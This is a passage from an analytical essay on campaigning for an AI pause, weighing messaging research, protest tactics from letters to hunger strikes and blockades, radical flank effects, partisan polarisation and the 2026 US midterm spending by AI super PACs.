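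If they are right, the ranking could change as AI accidents become familiar. Both experiments took place before the summer of 2026, when PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups surged after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's warning. Those volunteers joined a group that talks mainly about extinction. The news may have persuaded them more than PauseAI's message did, but if so, the news had made that message more believable.

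The recommendation to lead with jobs also has a weakness. People in the study's focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits the middling score for job loss in the British trial, and it suggests that a poll showing widespread worry about an issue isn't enough reason to build a message on it.

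The Seismic Foundation, where two of the study's four authors work, ran the largest of these polls. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. But when people ranked society's problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

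Some campaigners who want to drop the extinction message also cite Seismic to claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same 2025 survey, along with a British government one, and report that concern has held steady at around 60 percent. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so a two-year trend would need figures from another poll, which may have asked a different question. The claimed fall isn't safe to repeat until both numbers have been traced to their sources.

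Seismic's more useful contribution is probably its division of the public into groups. It asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then used a statistical model to sort the respondents into 20 clusters. From these it picked out five whose members were more inclined to take civic action and were either unusually worried about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it. A campaign with £100,000 a year can't reach everyone, so knowing who might act is more useful to it than a national average.

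Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test Bender and Gebru's objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Those who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe, and their concern about immediate harms did not fall. The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in a parliament or a newsroom, where time is limited.

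The extinction argument may also need more time to persuade people than a survey allows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

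The audience was friendly, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked later whether the change lasted. Still, the result suggests that newcomers who spend an evening on the argument can find it persuasive, which is a reason to use it in talks even if it does badly on leaflets.

### Recruiting people through other harms

The fight over data centres shows the case for leading with present harms. More than 800 American community groups in 49 states are organising against them. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and ended a project, while PauseAI UK's biggest march, held jointly with another group, drew about 300 people in a city of nine million.

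That comparison exaggerates the advantage of the message, because the demands were different too. The townspeople asked a local authority to refuse one building, which it had the power to do, while the marchers wanted an international agreement. Still, an extinction campaign clearly can't win over some people. One critic wrote that he thought the arguments for the extinction message were wrong and that he would never join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms already visible.

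PauseAI UK tries to reach such people while keeping its focus on extinction. It treats job automation and autonomous weapons as serious problems in themselves and as a "stepping stone" towards extinction, and presents all three as points on a spectrum that the world moves along as AI improves. The difficulty is getting recruits who are worried about jobs or weapons to worry about extinction too.

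One participant spent about a year at PauseAI Global thinking about whether people who join over other issues, such as copyright, come to worry about extinction. The participant at first expected that they might, because people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to share the moral concerns. But when the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The participant now thinks that extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does, and that any momentum gained through other issues would have pushed in the wrong direction.

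This is one person's account, and the participant doesn't know why the attempts failed. Copyright may have been a poor choice of issue, since it affects far fewer people than jobs or electricity bills. But unlike the two message experiments, these were real attempts to recruit people, and they are a reason to doubt that people worried about one harm from AI are ready to join a campaign about another.

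The participant didn't conclude that campaigners should ignore the news. When PauseAI protested about DeepMind's broken commitments, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care. Similarly, a director of PauseAI Australia says in a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that when someone raises data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction.

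If nobody does this, the demand can gradually change. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* discusses the fear that a pause won by other constituencies would lack the parts that matter most for preventing extinction, such as export controls and limits on what companies use internally. One reader pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. So a bill prompted by local anger can include measures against extinction. But if most of its supporters care about water and electricity, they may not notice when negotiators trade the export ban away.

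Supporters of the broader approach often cite Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on social media, helped to produce a law covering far more than the material she saw. The Act is an encouraging precedent for campaigns seeking audits and testing of AI, because a law to protect children from chatbots could need them too. A treaty halting frontier training would go much further than such a law, and so far nobody has shown that a campaign can get from one to the other.

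The last charge is dishonesty. If a group privately cares about extinction but publicly talks about jobs, its recruits may feel used when they find out, and opponents will make sure they do. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes meeting people in unions, churches and town halls on issues they already care about, while being open that the campaigners have their own agenda. That seems fair. A group can honestly start with job losses if it believes they are a serious problem and doesn't hide its main concern, but it would be dishonest to print a claim about data centres' water use that its own staff think is exaggerated, however well the claim performs in a trial.

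### One message for two audiences

Suppose a British group wants compulsory independent testing of the most powerful AI systems now, and an international pause as soon as governments can agree on one. It plans to approach parents at a local school and their member of parliament. For the parents, it might write:

> Chatbots reached our children before any law required independent safety tests. British law still doesn't require them for the far more powerful systems companies are now building. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Please ask our MP to support compulsory testing and an international pause.

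The message starts with children because the parents in Seismic's research were worried about them, and because all three messages about children did consistently well in the American message test. It then connects chatbots with extinction through the lack of testing. It also gives parents something to do that a specific person can respond to.

The member of parliament needs a different opening:

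> In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, was 5 percent. The AI Security Institute can test the most powerful systems only if their developers agree. Will you support a law requiring developers to allow testing, and ask ministers to seek talks on an international pause? Many of the constituents who signed this letter are parents whose first concern was chatbots.

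Here extinction comes first. ControlAI, with a team of three, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, so the subject evidently doesn't put off everyone in Parliament. The last sentence gives the MP an honest account of why the parents signed. Without it, she might think they were worried about extinction, then discover at the first public meeting that they wanted to talk about their children's phones.

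Cutting the sentence about extinction from the parents' leaflet might bring in more letters, since it is probably the least popular part. But the letters would be about chatbots, and the MP could satisfy the parents who wrote them with a child safety law. If the group wants to know how many letters it loses by including the sentence, it can deliver two versions of the leaflet at random, one opening with children and the other with extinction, and count the letters each produces. It would have to deliver about 3,800 of each to reliably tell a response rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent.

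## Choosing between marches, disruption and quieter methods

Once a group has a demand and a message, it has to decide how disruptive to be. A letter to a politician annoys nobody, but hardly anyone hears about it. Protesters who block a road may get on the evening news, but many viewers will sympathise with the drivers. People worried about AI have tried most methods between these two, and in 2026 one man allegedly tried something much worse.

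### Letters and meetings

Letters and meetings are the safest methods because a volunteer who makes a poor impression on a member of parliament loses the campaign only that politician's goodwill, and the public never finds out. A few letters may also be enough when the subject is new. One PauseAI volunteer estimates, based on personal interviews, that five to ten personal letters can significantly change a politician's stance. This is an activist's guess and probably applies only to politicians who haven't yet taken a position, but it is consistent with the single Tasmanian letter that led to the offer of a meeting.

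The drawback of quiet methods is that they rarely reach strangers. ControlAI can brief lawmakers with a handful of staff, but a group that wants to show politicians it has public support needs to recruit people to write letters.

### Marches, and whether small ones do harm

A legal march can attract recruits and reporters, and nobody has to risk arrest to join it. People disagree about whether a very small march does more harm than good.

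Thane Ruthenis, in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and on the first attempt, because a failed attempt leaves the listener with an opinion that the next one has to overcome. In early 2025 most people had never heard the case for extinction-level risk. Ruthenis feared that if they first heard it at a tiny protest, they would associate it with "crazy fringe protestors" and be harder to persuade later.

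He also doubts that small protests can grow before the public knows about the issue, because people who have never thought about AI have no hidden opinion for a protest to bring out. In his model, each protest shows other people that they aren't alone, so some of them join the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in a city will protest by themselves, 20 more will join after seeing 10, and 50 more after seeing 30. Three protests in a row would draw 10, 30 and 80 people. But if the group of 20 won't join until they have seen 15, the second protest will draw the same 10 people as the first, and so will every protest after it.

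Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests" and that the fear of backfire was baseless. When Ruthenis asked for evidence, she said that no good dataset exists and that she was confident in her model of social change. He admitted that his own model was intuitive too. Another participant remembered the protests against SOPA, an American internet bill, and against a new railway station in Stuttgart as large almost from the start. Someone else pointed out that the Stuttgart protests drew on a long history of environmental protest in southern Germany. So big protests may well need experienced organisers, but they don't always need earlier small protests on the same subject.

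Events since then partly support each of them. Elmore said at the time that her San Francisco protests had stayed at 25 to 40 people. Marches there and in London drew hundreds in 2026, so the small protests evidently didn't prevent larger ones. But the San Francisco marches had a different organiser, Michaël Trazzi, and they came after a year of alarming news about AI, which is roughly the order Ruthenis recommended. Because of that news, a small protest is also much less likely now to be anyone's first encounter with the subject, so his objection is weaker in Britain and the United States than it was in early 2025. It could still apply in countries where few people have heard the argument.

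### Hunger strikes

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop racing to build more capable AI. He went without food for about a month. In London, Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier systems if the other major companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet stopped about a week later.

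Neither company gave the strikers what they asked for. Four months later, Hassabis said "I think so" when an interviewer asked about a collective pause, which is close to what the London strikers wanted. They may have helped to get people asking about a pause, but the interviewer could easily have thought of the question without them.

Three hunger strikers got press coverage that a march of three would never have received. Hunger strikes may also cause less resentment than other drastic methods, because they inconvenience nobody else. But the striker can suffer lasting injury or die, so the choice of demand matters a great deal. An executive can make a one-sentence statement in an afternoon, but cannot deliver an international pause in a month. Someone who fasts for a pause will therefore have to give up without it or carry on into serious danger.

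A campaign that celebrates one hunger striker can't choose who will strike next. One later striker outside Anthropic was only 22. Organisers who believe extinction is close should be especially careful about celebrating hunger strikes, because that belief can make almost any sacrifice seem reasonable to a frightened volunteer.

### Blockades

Police have arrested Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, while some members were on trial, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a subpoena on stage at a public event. This made the news, and a trial also lets defendants explain in public why they thought the danger justified breaking the law.

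A blockade is meant to pressure its target directly as well as attract attention. The direct pressure works better against a refinery than against an AI company. Tankers can't leave a blocked refinery, but OpenAI's systems run in data centres far from its offices, and its researchers can work from home. Blocking the offices inconveniences employees, some of whom share the protesters' fears and might one day resign or speak out.

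Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg, advises protesters not to aim only for maximum attention. If the public sees a protest as legitimate, media coverage is more likely to focus on the issue than on the conflict around the protest. A story about a subpoena served on stage, for example, could entertain readers without explaining why some people think AI might kill them.

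### How people turn against protesters but keep the cause

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how disruption affects public support. The participants were Americans recruited online, 3,399 in all according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). They read about moderate or extreme protests by movements including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups. Extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, were harmful to other people, highly disruptive or both.

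In all six experiments, people who read about extreme protests supported the movement less. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their politics. In an early version of the research, support for one fictional animal rights group averaged 3.07 when its members marched peacefully and 2.60 when they broke the law, for instance by entering a testing laboratory. Support was no lower in the most extreme version, where it averaged 2.62.

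Feinberg and colleagues argue that when observers judge a protest immoral, they feel less emotional connection with the protesters, then identify with them less, and so withdraw their support. The other half of the activist's dilemma is that extreme protests attract more publicity, but that finding comes from earlier studies and wasn't tested in the six experiments. The early version also found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected those tactics to win public support, so an organiser's instinct about how a blockade will look is not very reliable.

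Polls taken around real protests have given more favourable results for the protesters' cause. In April 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, blocked refineries and fuel depots while Extinction Rebellion held its own protests. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey three separate groups of about 2,000 people, one before the protests, one during them and one after most of them. By the end, 56 percent of people opposed Just Stop Oil's protests and 18 percent supported them. But average support for the group's goals went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error allowed for at most a very slight fall.

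The questions about those goals didn't mention Just Stop Oil, which helps explain how people could dislike the protesters without changing their opinion of the policy. People who have worried about the climate for years have reasons that don't depend on the protesters. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar split in experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, who had 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The blockade lowered support for the group in both samples, but it also made the British adults more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than the rally did. Nylund suggests that climate change may be so widely recognised that opinion on it no longer depends much on the activists.

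Someone who says "I agree with the cause, but I can't stand their methods" may have agreed before the protest, and might agree more strongly if it had never happened. So the remark may not show that the protest worked, though defenders of disruption sometimes treat it as a sign of success.

The strongest evidence against disruptive tactics is *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, a preprint about a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French people. The experiment compared a control condition with a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

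The French experiment and the British polls could both be right. Everyone in the experiment read about a protest, but only 5.3 percent of people in the last British survey said they knew a great deal about Just Stop Oil's protests. If a blockade lowered support for a policy by 5 points among those people and didn't change anyone else's opinion, national support would fall by about a quarter of a point, which is too little for a survey of 2,000 people to detect. The polls also had no comparison group, so another event, such as the war in Ukraine, could have raised support while the protests lowered it.

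*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* followed the same group over a longer period, using media analysis and opinion surveys. It found that the protests got a lot of coverage and didn't turn the public or policymakers against cutting emissions to net zero. Their effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were less clear.

AI campaigners should be cautious about relying on this reassurance. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest is unlikely to shift opinion on a cause that people have long debated in moral terms. Most people have known about climate change for decades, but many have barely thought about superintelligence. They tell pollsters that they favour caution, but a hostile news story may change their minds more easily because they have rarely had to defend that opinion. Many of them may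 also have heard the argument mainly from protesters.

### Property damage and violence

The case for damaging property is that it costs a company money and is hard to ignore. The established AI campaigns haven't adopted it, and Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don't More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) reports that it remains unpopular even in the much older climate movement. Damage to infrastructure was the most extreme of the four actions in the French experiment. Even symbolic damage can lose sympathisers. Two Just Stop Oil protesters who threw soup over a Van Gogh painting in 2022 received prison sentences of 20 months and two years. In YouGov's *But what forms of climate protest would the public find acceptable?*, 73 percent of Britons thought the sentences about right or not harsh enough, as did 58 percent of those who wanted the government to do more about climate change.

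Sabotage is also a poor way to pursue an AI pause. Destroying chips in California would slow one company while its rivals carried on, and governments would probably treat the movement as a security threat. Campaigners who need those governments to negotiate a treaty would then struggle to get a meeting.

The first serious alarm about violence came from inside the movement. In late 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its co-founders after a dispute about the organisation, and he disappeared days later. Other members feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and he was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI acted responsibly in raising the alarm, but much of the public probably first heard of the group through the lockdown.

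In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, and federal prosecutors alleged in a criminal complaint that he was carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity. That allegation isn't a court's finding, but if it is true, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive.

PauseAI condemned the attack and confirmed that the suspect had joined its Discord server, a chat forum open to anyone. Altman asked for calmer rhetoric, and some supporters of rapid AI development blamed people who warn about extinction. That accusation is too broad, because Hinton and Bengio give the same warning and one man's crime has no bearing on whether they are right. But a group that tells thousands of strangers they may soon be killed has to consider that a few of them could become dangerous.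 It can say often and publicly that violence is wrong and would make a treaty less likely.

Wasow's study of the 1968 riots suggests that violence can lose a cause votes, but an attack on one house is very different from riots in many cities. Such an attack is more likely to reduce outsiders' access to AI companies, because executives who fear for their families will be less willing to talk to campaigners, and companies will have a good excuse for telling outsiders less.

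### Do radicals help or discredit moderates?

Some activists who would never block a door themselves are glad that others do. They hope for a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme groups increase support for its moderates by making them look reasonable. The effect can be negative if the public blames the moderates for what the extremists do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 people and one about climate with 1,656. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, but the second was always the same moderate group. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil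 fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. In the animal rights experiment, it rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Support for the animal rights radicals fell by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. A radical aim, unlike radical tactics, had no clear effect on support for the moderates. On this evidence, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make a pause look moderate, but its blockades might help.

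Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and the contrast was fresh in their minds. They also warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were one.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect and whether it exists. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. In one, about university catering in Britain, a radical flank increased support for moderates. In the other, about fracking in the United States, it only reduced support for the radicals. The French experiment found no benefit for moderates. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polling in which support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent around a wave of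 Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Unlike the experiments, the polling is real-world evidence, but the fund pays for climate activism, and the before-and-after figures don't show what else changed opinion in between.

Radicals might also help by making it riskier for officials to ignore the moderates, since refusing to compromise with a peaceful movement may drive its members towards a violent one. People who make this argument often cite Martin Luther King, whose peaceful movement existed alongside more militant ones. But King's campaign used illegal sit-ins and marches, so its success doesn't show that a lawful movement needs violent allies.

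Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct, but he thinks this is very unlikely in AI safety. Few people outside the field know its arguments or history, so a televised protest will shape their view of everyone in it. Activists and policy experts may also share funders, which makes it easy for opponents to link them. He concludes that experts who have never attended a march will be blamed for the protest movement's worst moments, and he advises funders and policy organisations to keep away from it.

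PauseAI Global and PauseAI US are separate organisations, but they share a name, so their formal separation would do very little to protect one from the other's actions. If an American volunteer were arrested for damaging a data centre, the headlines would refer to "PauseAI", and the British chapter would have to explain to every politician it had briefed that it had no control over the volunteer or PauseAI US.

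Both organisations keep to lawful methods, so they haven't yet had to share a name while using very different tactics. Stop AI does use different tactics, and the evidence from Simpson and colleagues suggests that this difference matters most. But two of its founders met through PauseAI, and its name is easy to confuse with Stop the AI Race, whose lawful marches Trazzi organised after his hunger strike. An opponent could therefore present all of these groups as one movement while inventing almost nothing.

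Leicht is probably right that distance is hard to keep, but there is less evidence of the damage he predicts. Three months after the attack on Altman's home, Illinois adopted its audit law almost unanimously. This suggests that officials can still separate a policy from the worst act associated with it, although state legislators may not have connected the attack with the law. One law also can't rule out that some experts lost influence.

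## Keeping the cause from turning partisan or being taken over

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting agree, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Most ordinary laws need 60 of the 100 senators. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that a spokesman for Leading the Future, the AI industry's biggest political fund, stressed this after the November 2026 elections. So an American campaign for a pause can't succeed with support from only one party.

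### How an issue becomes partisan

Most voters don't have time to study a new technology, so they rely on politicians they already trust. The political scientist John Zaller described the consequences in a 1992 book. When leaders of both parties roughly agree, the opinions of voters who follow the news shift in the same direction, whichever party they support. When the leaders disagree, these voters hear both messages but mostly accept their own side's, so their opinions move apart. People who ignore politics hear neither message and change their opinions least.

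In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how far party loyalty can outweigh a policy's content. He gave American students a proposal for either a generous or a strict welfare program. Liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one when he didn't say which party backed it. Once he named the party, students followed their own, even if it backed the version they would otherwise have disliked. They also believed they had judged the proposal on its merits.

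Once voters have sorted themselves like this, politicians can no longer safely disagree with their own side. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, supported a carbon tax and lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. He had annoyed conservatives on other issues too, so the tax may not be why he lost, but few of his colleagues would have wanted to take the same risk.

### What happened to climate opinion

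In 1997 just under half of Democrats and of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so but only about two-fifths of Republicans, a gap of some 35 points. By 2021 the gap was around 50 points. Scientists grew more certain over those years, so weaker evidence can't explain the split.

Part of the partisan divide over climate change opened in autumn 1997, when the Clinton administration tried to build public support for the Kyoto treaty talks and its opponents argued back. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate. Democrats and Republicans had moved apart, but average opinion had hardly changed, so the average alone would not have shown the campaign's effect.

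Researchers disagree about who was most responsible for making climate change a partisan issue. The sociologist Justin Farrell analysed 20 years of writing by 164 organisations that opposed action on climate change. In 2016 he reported that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material, though this doesn't show that many voters read it. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that organised sceptics appeared in major news outlets much less often than politicians, especially Democratic ones. In a later study, they found that Republican voters became more sceptical after Democrats featured more in the coverage. This suggests that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democratic leaders, not just following their own.

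Industry may still have mattered more than the news coverage implies, because companies could lobby Republican politicians in private or reach voters through conservative media. But Robert Brulle and colleagues tracked public concern from 2002 to 2010 and also found that politicians' positions had a large effect, while new scientific information had very little.

Protesters are less likely to have caused the gap, because it opened before the biggest American marches. The People's Climate March in New York drew some 300,000 people in 2014, six years after the gap reached 35 points. Britain had plenty of climate activism too, yet only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008. In 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal the act, so the British consensus also depended on party leaders. Activists may have contributed to the gap indirectly by winning over Democrats such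 as Al Gore, who then became the cause's best-known advocates. If so, campaigners against AI should worry at least as much about which politicians take up their demand as about how their marches look.

### Where AI stands

Opinion on AI is much less divided by party. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. But the parties differed more in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which asked whether AI was developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans and 64 percent of Americans overall (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

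That gap of roughly 25 points is already large. If the climate gap grew steadily between 1997 and 2008, it would have taken about eight years to reach that size. The comparison is loose, because the climate question was about a fact and the AI question is about a judgement of pace. Some Democrats may say "too fast" because they don't trust President Trump to regulate AI, in which case the gap could shrink under a Democratic president.

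The same poll found more agreement about the goal. About eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans. Few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

In a Politico poll in September, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). So the parties seem to disagree less about the danger than about what to give up to avoid it. Climate campaigners had a harder problem, because many Republicans came to doubt that the danger existed. A treaty that also bound China would meet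 much of the Republican objection, but the poll question about slowing down and falling behind didn't include that option.

Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and in late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". If Zaller is right, many Republican voters will follow him. But the Los Angeles Times reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and some prominent Republicans have taken the other side. Leicht recalls that Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn led opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025.

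### Money and the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
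|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |

The two spending totals add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites $79 million, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker covers only House and Senate races, so it leaves out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. That omission explains only a small part of the difference, so neither total is precise.

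The number of winners each network backed is weak evidence of its influence. Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one contested race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but she lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

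The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was running in a Democratic primary for the House. The networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not clearly gain an ally. The race made OpenAI employees so angry that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

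Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with some of their victories. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation in *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But a few days before the election, HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Both findings could be right, because people readily call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name.

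Republicans also had many other reasons to lose. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The results show that politicians can campaign against the AI industry and win, but not that AI decided the election, and they provide almost no evidence about support for a pause.

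The victory could still harm the campaign for a pause. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, so Republicans considering backing AI safety may now see Public First's help as less valuable. Meanwhile, leading Democrats have taken up the issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and that Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said technology leaders were warning that AI risked human extinction while they built bunkers. Ossoff is a possible presidential candidate in 2028, so he could bring the warning to far more people than any march has. But if Merkley and Stecula are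 right about climate, hearing it mainly from Democrats could make Republicans less likely to believe it.

Some Republicans remain open to regulation. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting him.

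### When organising makes real support look fake

Astroturfing means presenting funded and organised support as if it were spontaneous. Leicht thinks that even an honest movement could be mistaken for astroturfing, and that the suspicion would then spread to people the movement had never contacted. He argues that when a few thousand people call their senators, the senators treat the calls mainly as evidence of what many more voters feel, and don't care much about the callers' own votes. If they learn that a funded group recruited the callers, they stop treating the calls as evidence.

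Recruiting people to write letters could make the letters weaker evidence of what voters care about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her voters care strongly about AI, and then she receives 100 letters. Without a campaign, the chance of receiving that many would be 60 percent if voters cared strongly and 5 percent if they didn't, so the letters should raise her estimate to 75 percent. If a campaign were recruiting letter-writers and those chances were 90 percent and 60 percent, the same 100 letters should raise her estimate only to about 27 percent.

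Leicht's main example is the 2025 fight over the federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. He thinks the calls against the ban worked because senators believed they were genuine and the ban's supporters had no good answer. If safety groups had spent the previous year recruiting on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have blamed them for the calls. PauseAI contributed, but Leicht thinks its role was too small beside Bannon's to attract that accusation. He adds that senior Trump administration officials already track who funds AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice they can link to the field's major donors.

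In the example, though, the recruited letters still raise the senator's estimate a little. They do harm by making spontaneous letters less convincing, which matters only if people would have written anyway. The first political staffers PauseAI's volunteer met in Australia had never heard from a constituent about AI, so there was no spontaneous support for him to discredit.

Politicians can also now check organised support against evidence that no safety group created. A senator who doubts that the letters she receives reflect wider opinion can look at the exit polls or at local votes on data centres. She had much less of this evidence in 2025, so Leicht's argument was stronger when he wrote it. It still applies to extinction risk and to a pause, because polls and votes on other AI issues don't show how many people care about either.

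Funders are probably a bigger weakness than organisers. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, which is hardly enough to manufacture public concern. Public First spent about a hundred times as much and has the support of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Sledge reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go towards elections. Opponents could use this funding to portray public worry about AI as one company's attack on its rivals, and could make the same accusation against groups that Anthropic has never funded.

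### Who ends up using the support

A campaign can convince politicians that its support is genuine and still lose control of that support. In the online discussion of PauseAI's 2026 fundraising statement, a participant passed on an argument from a private group chat. According to this argument, PauseAI is trying to gather a lot of political will, but the people gathering it aren't highly skilled politicians. Skilled politicians tend to take over support that nobody skilled already controls, and they have no particular reason to want what its creators wanted. PauseAI may intend to build support for a treaty, but it would be building support for whatever those politicians prefer.

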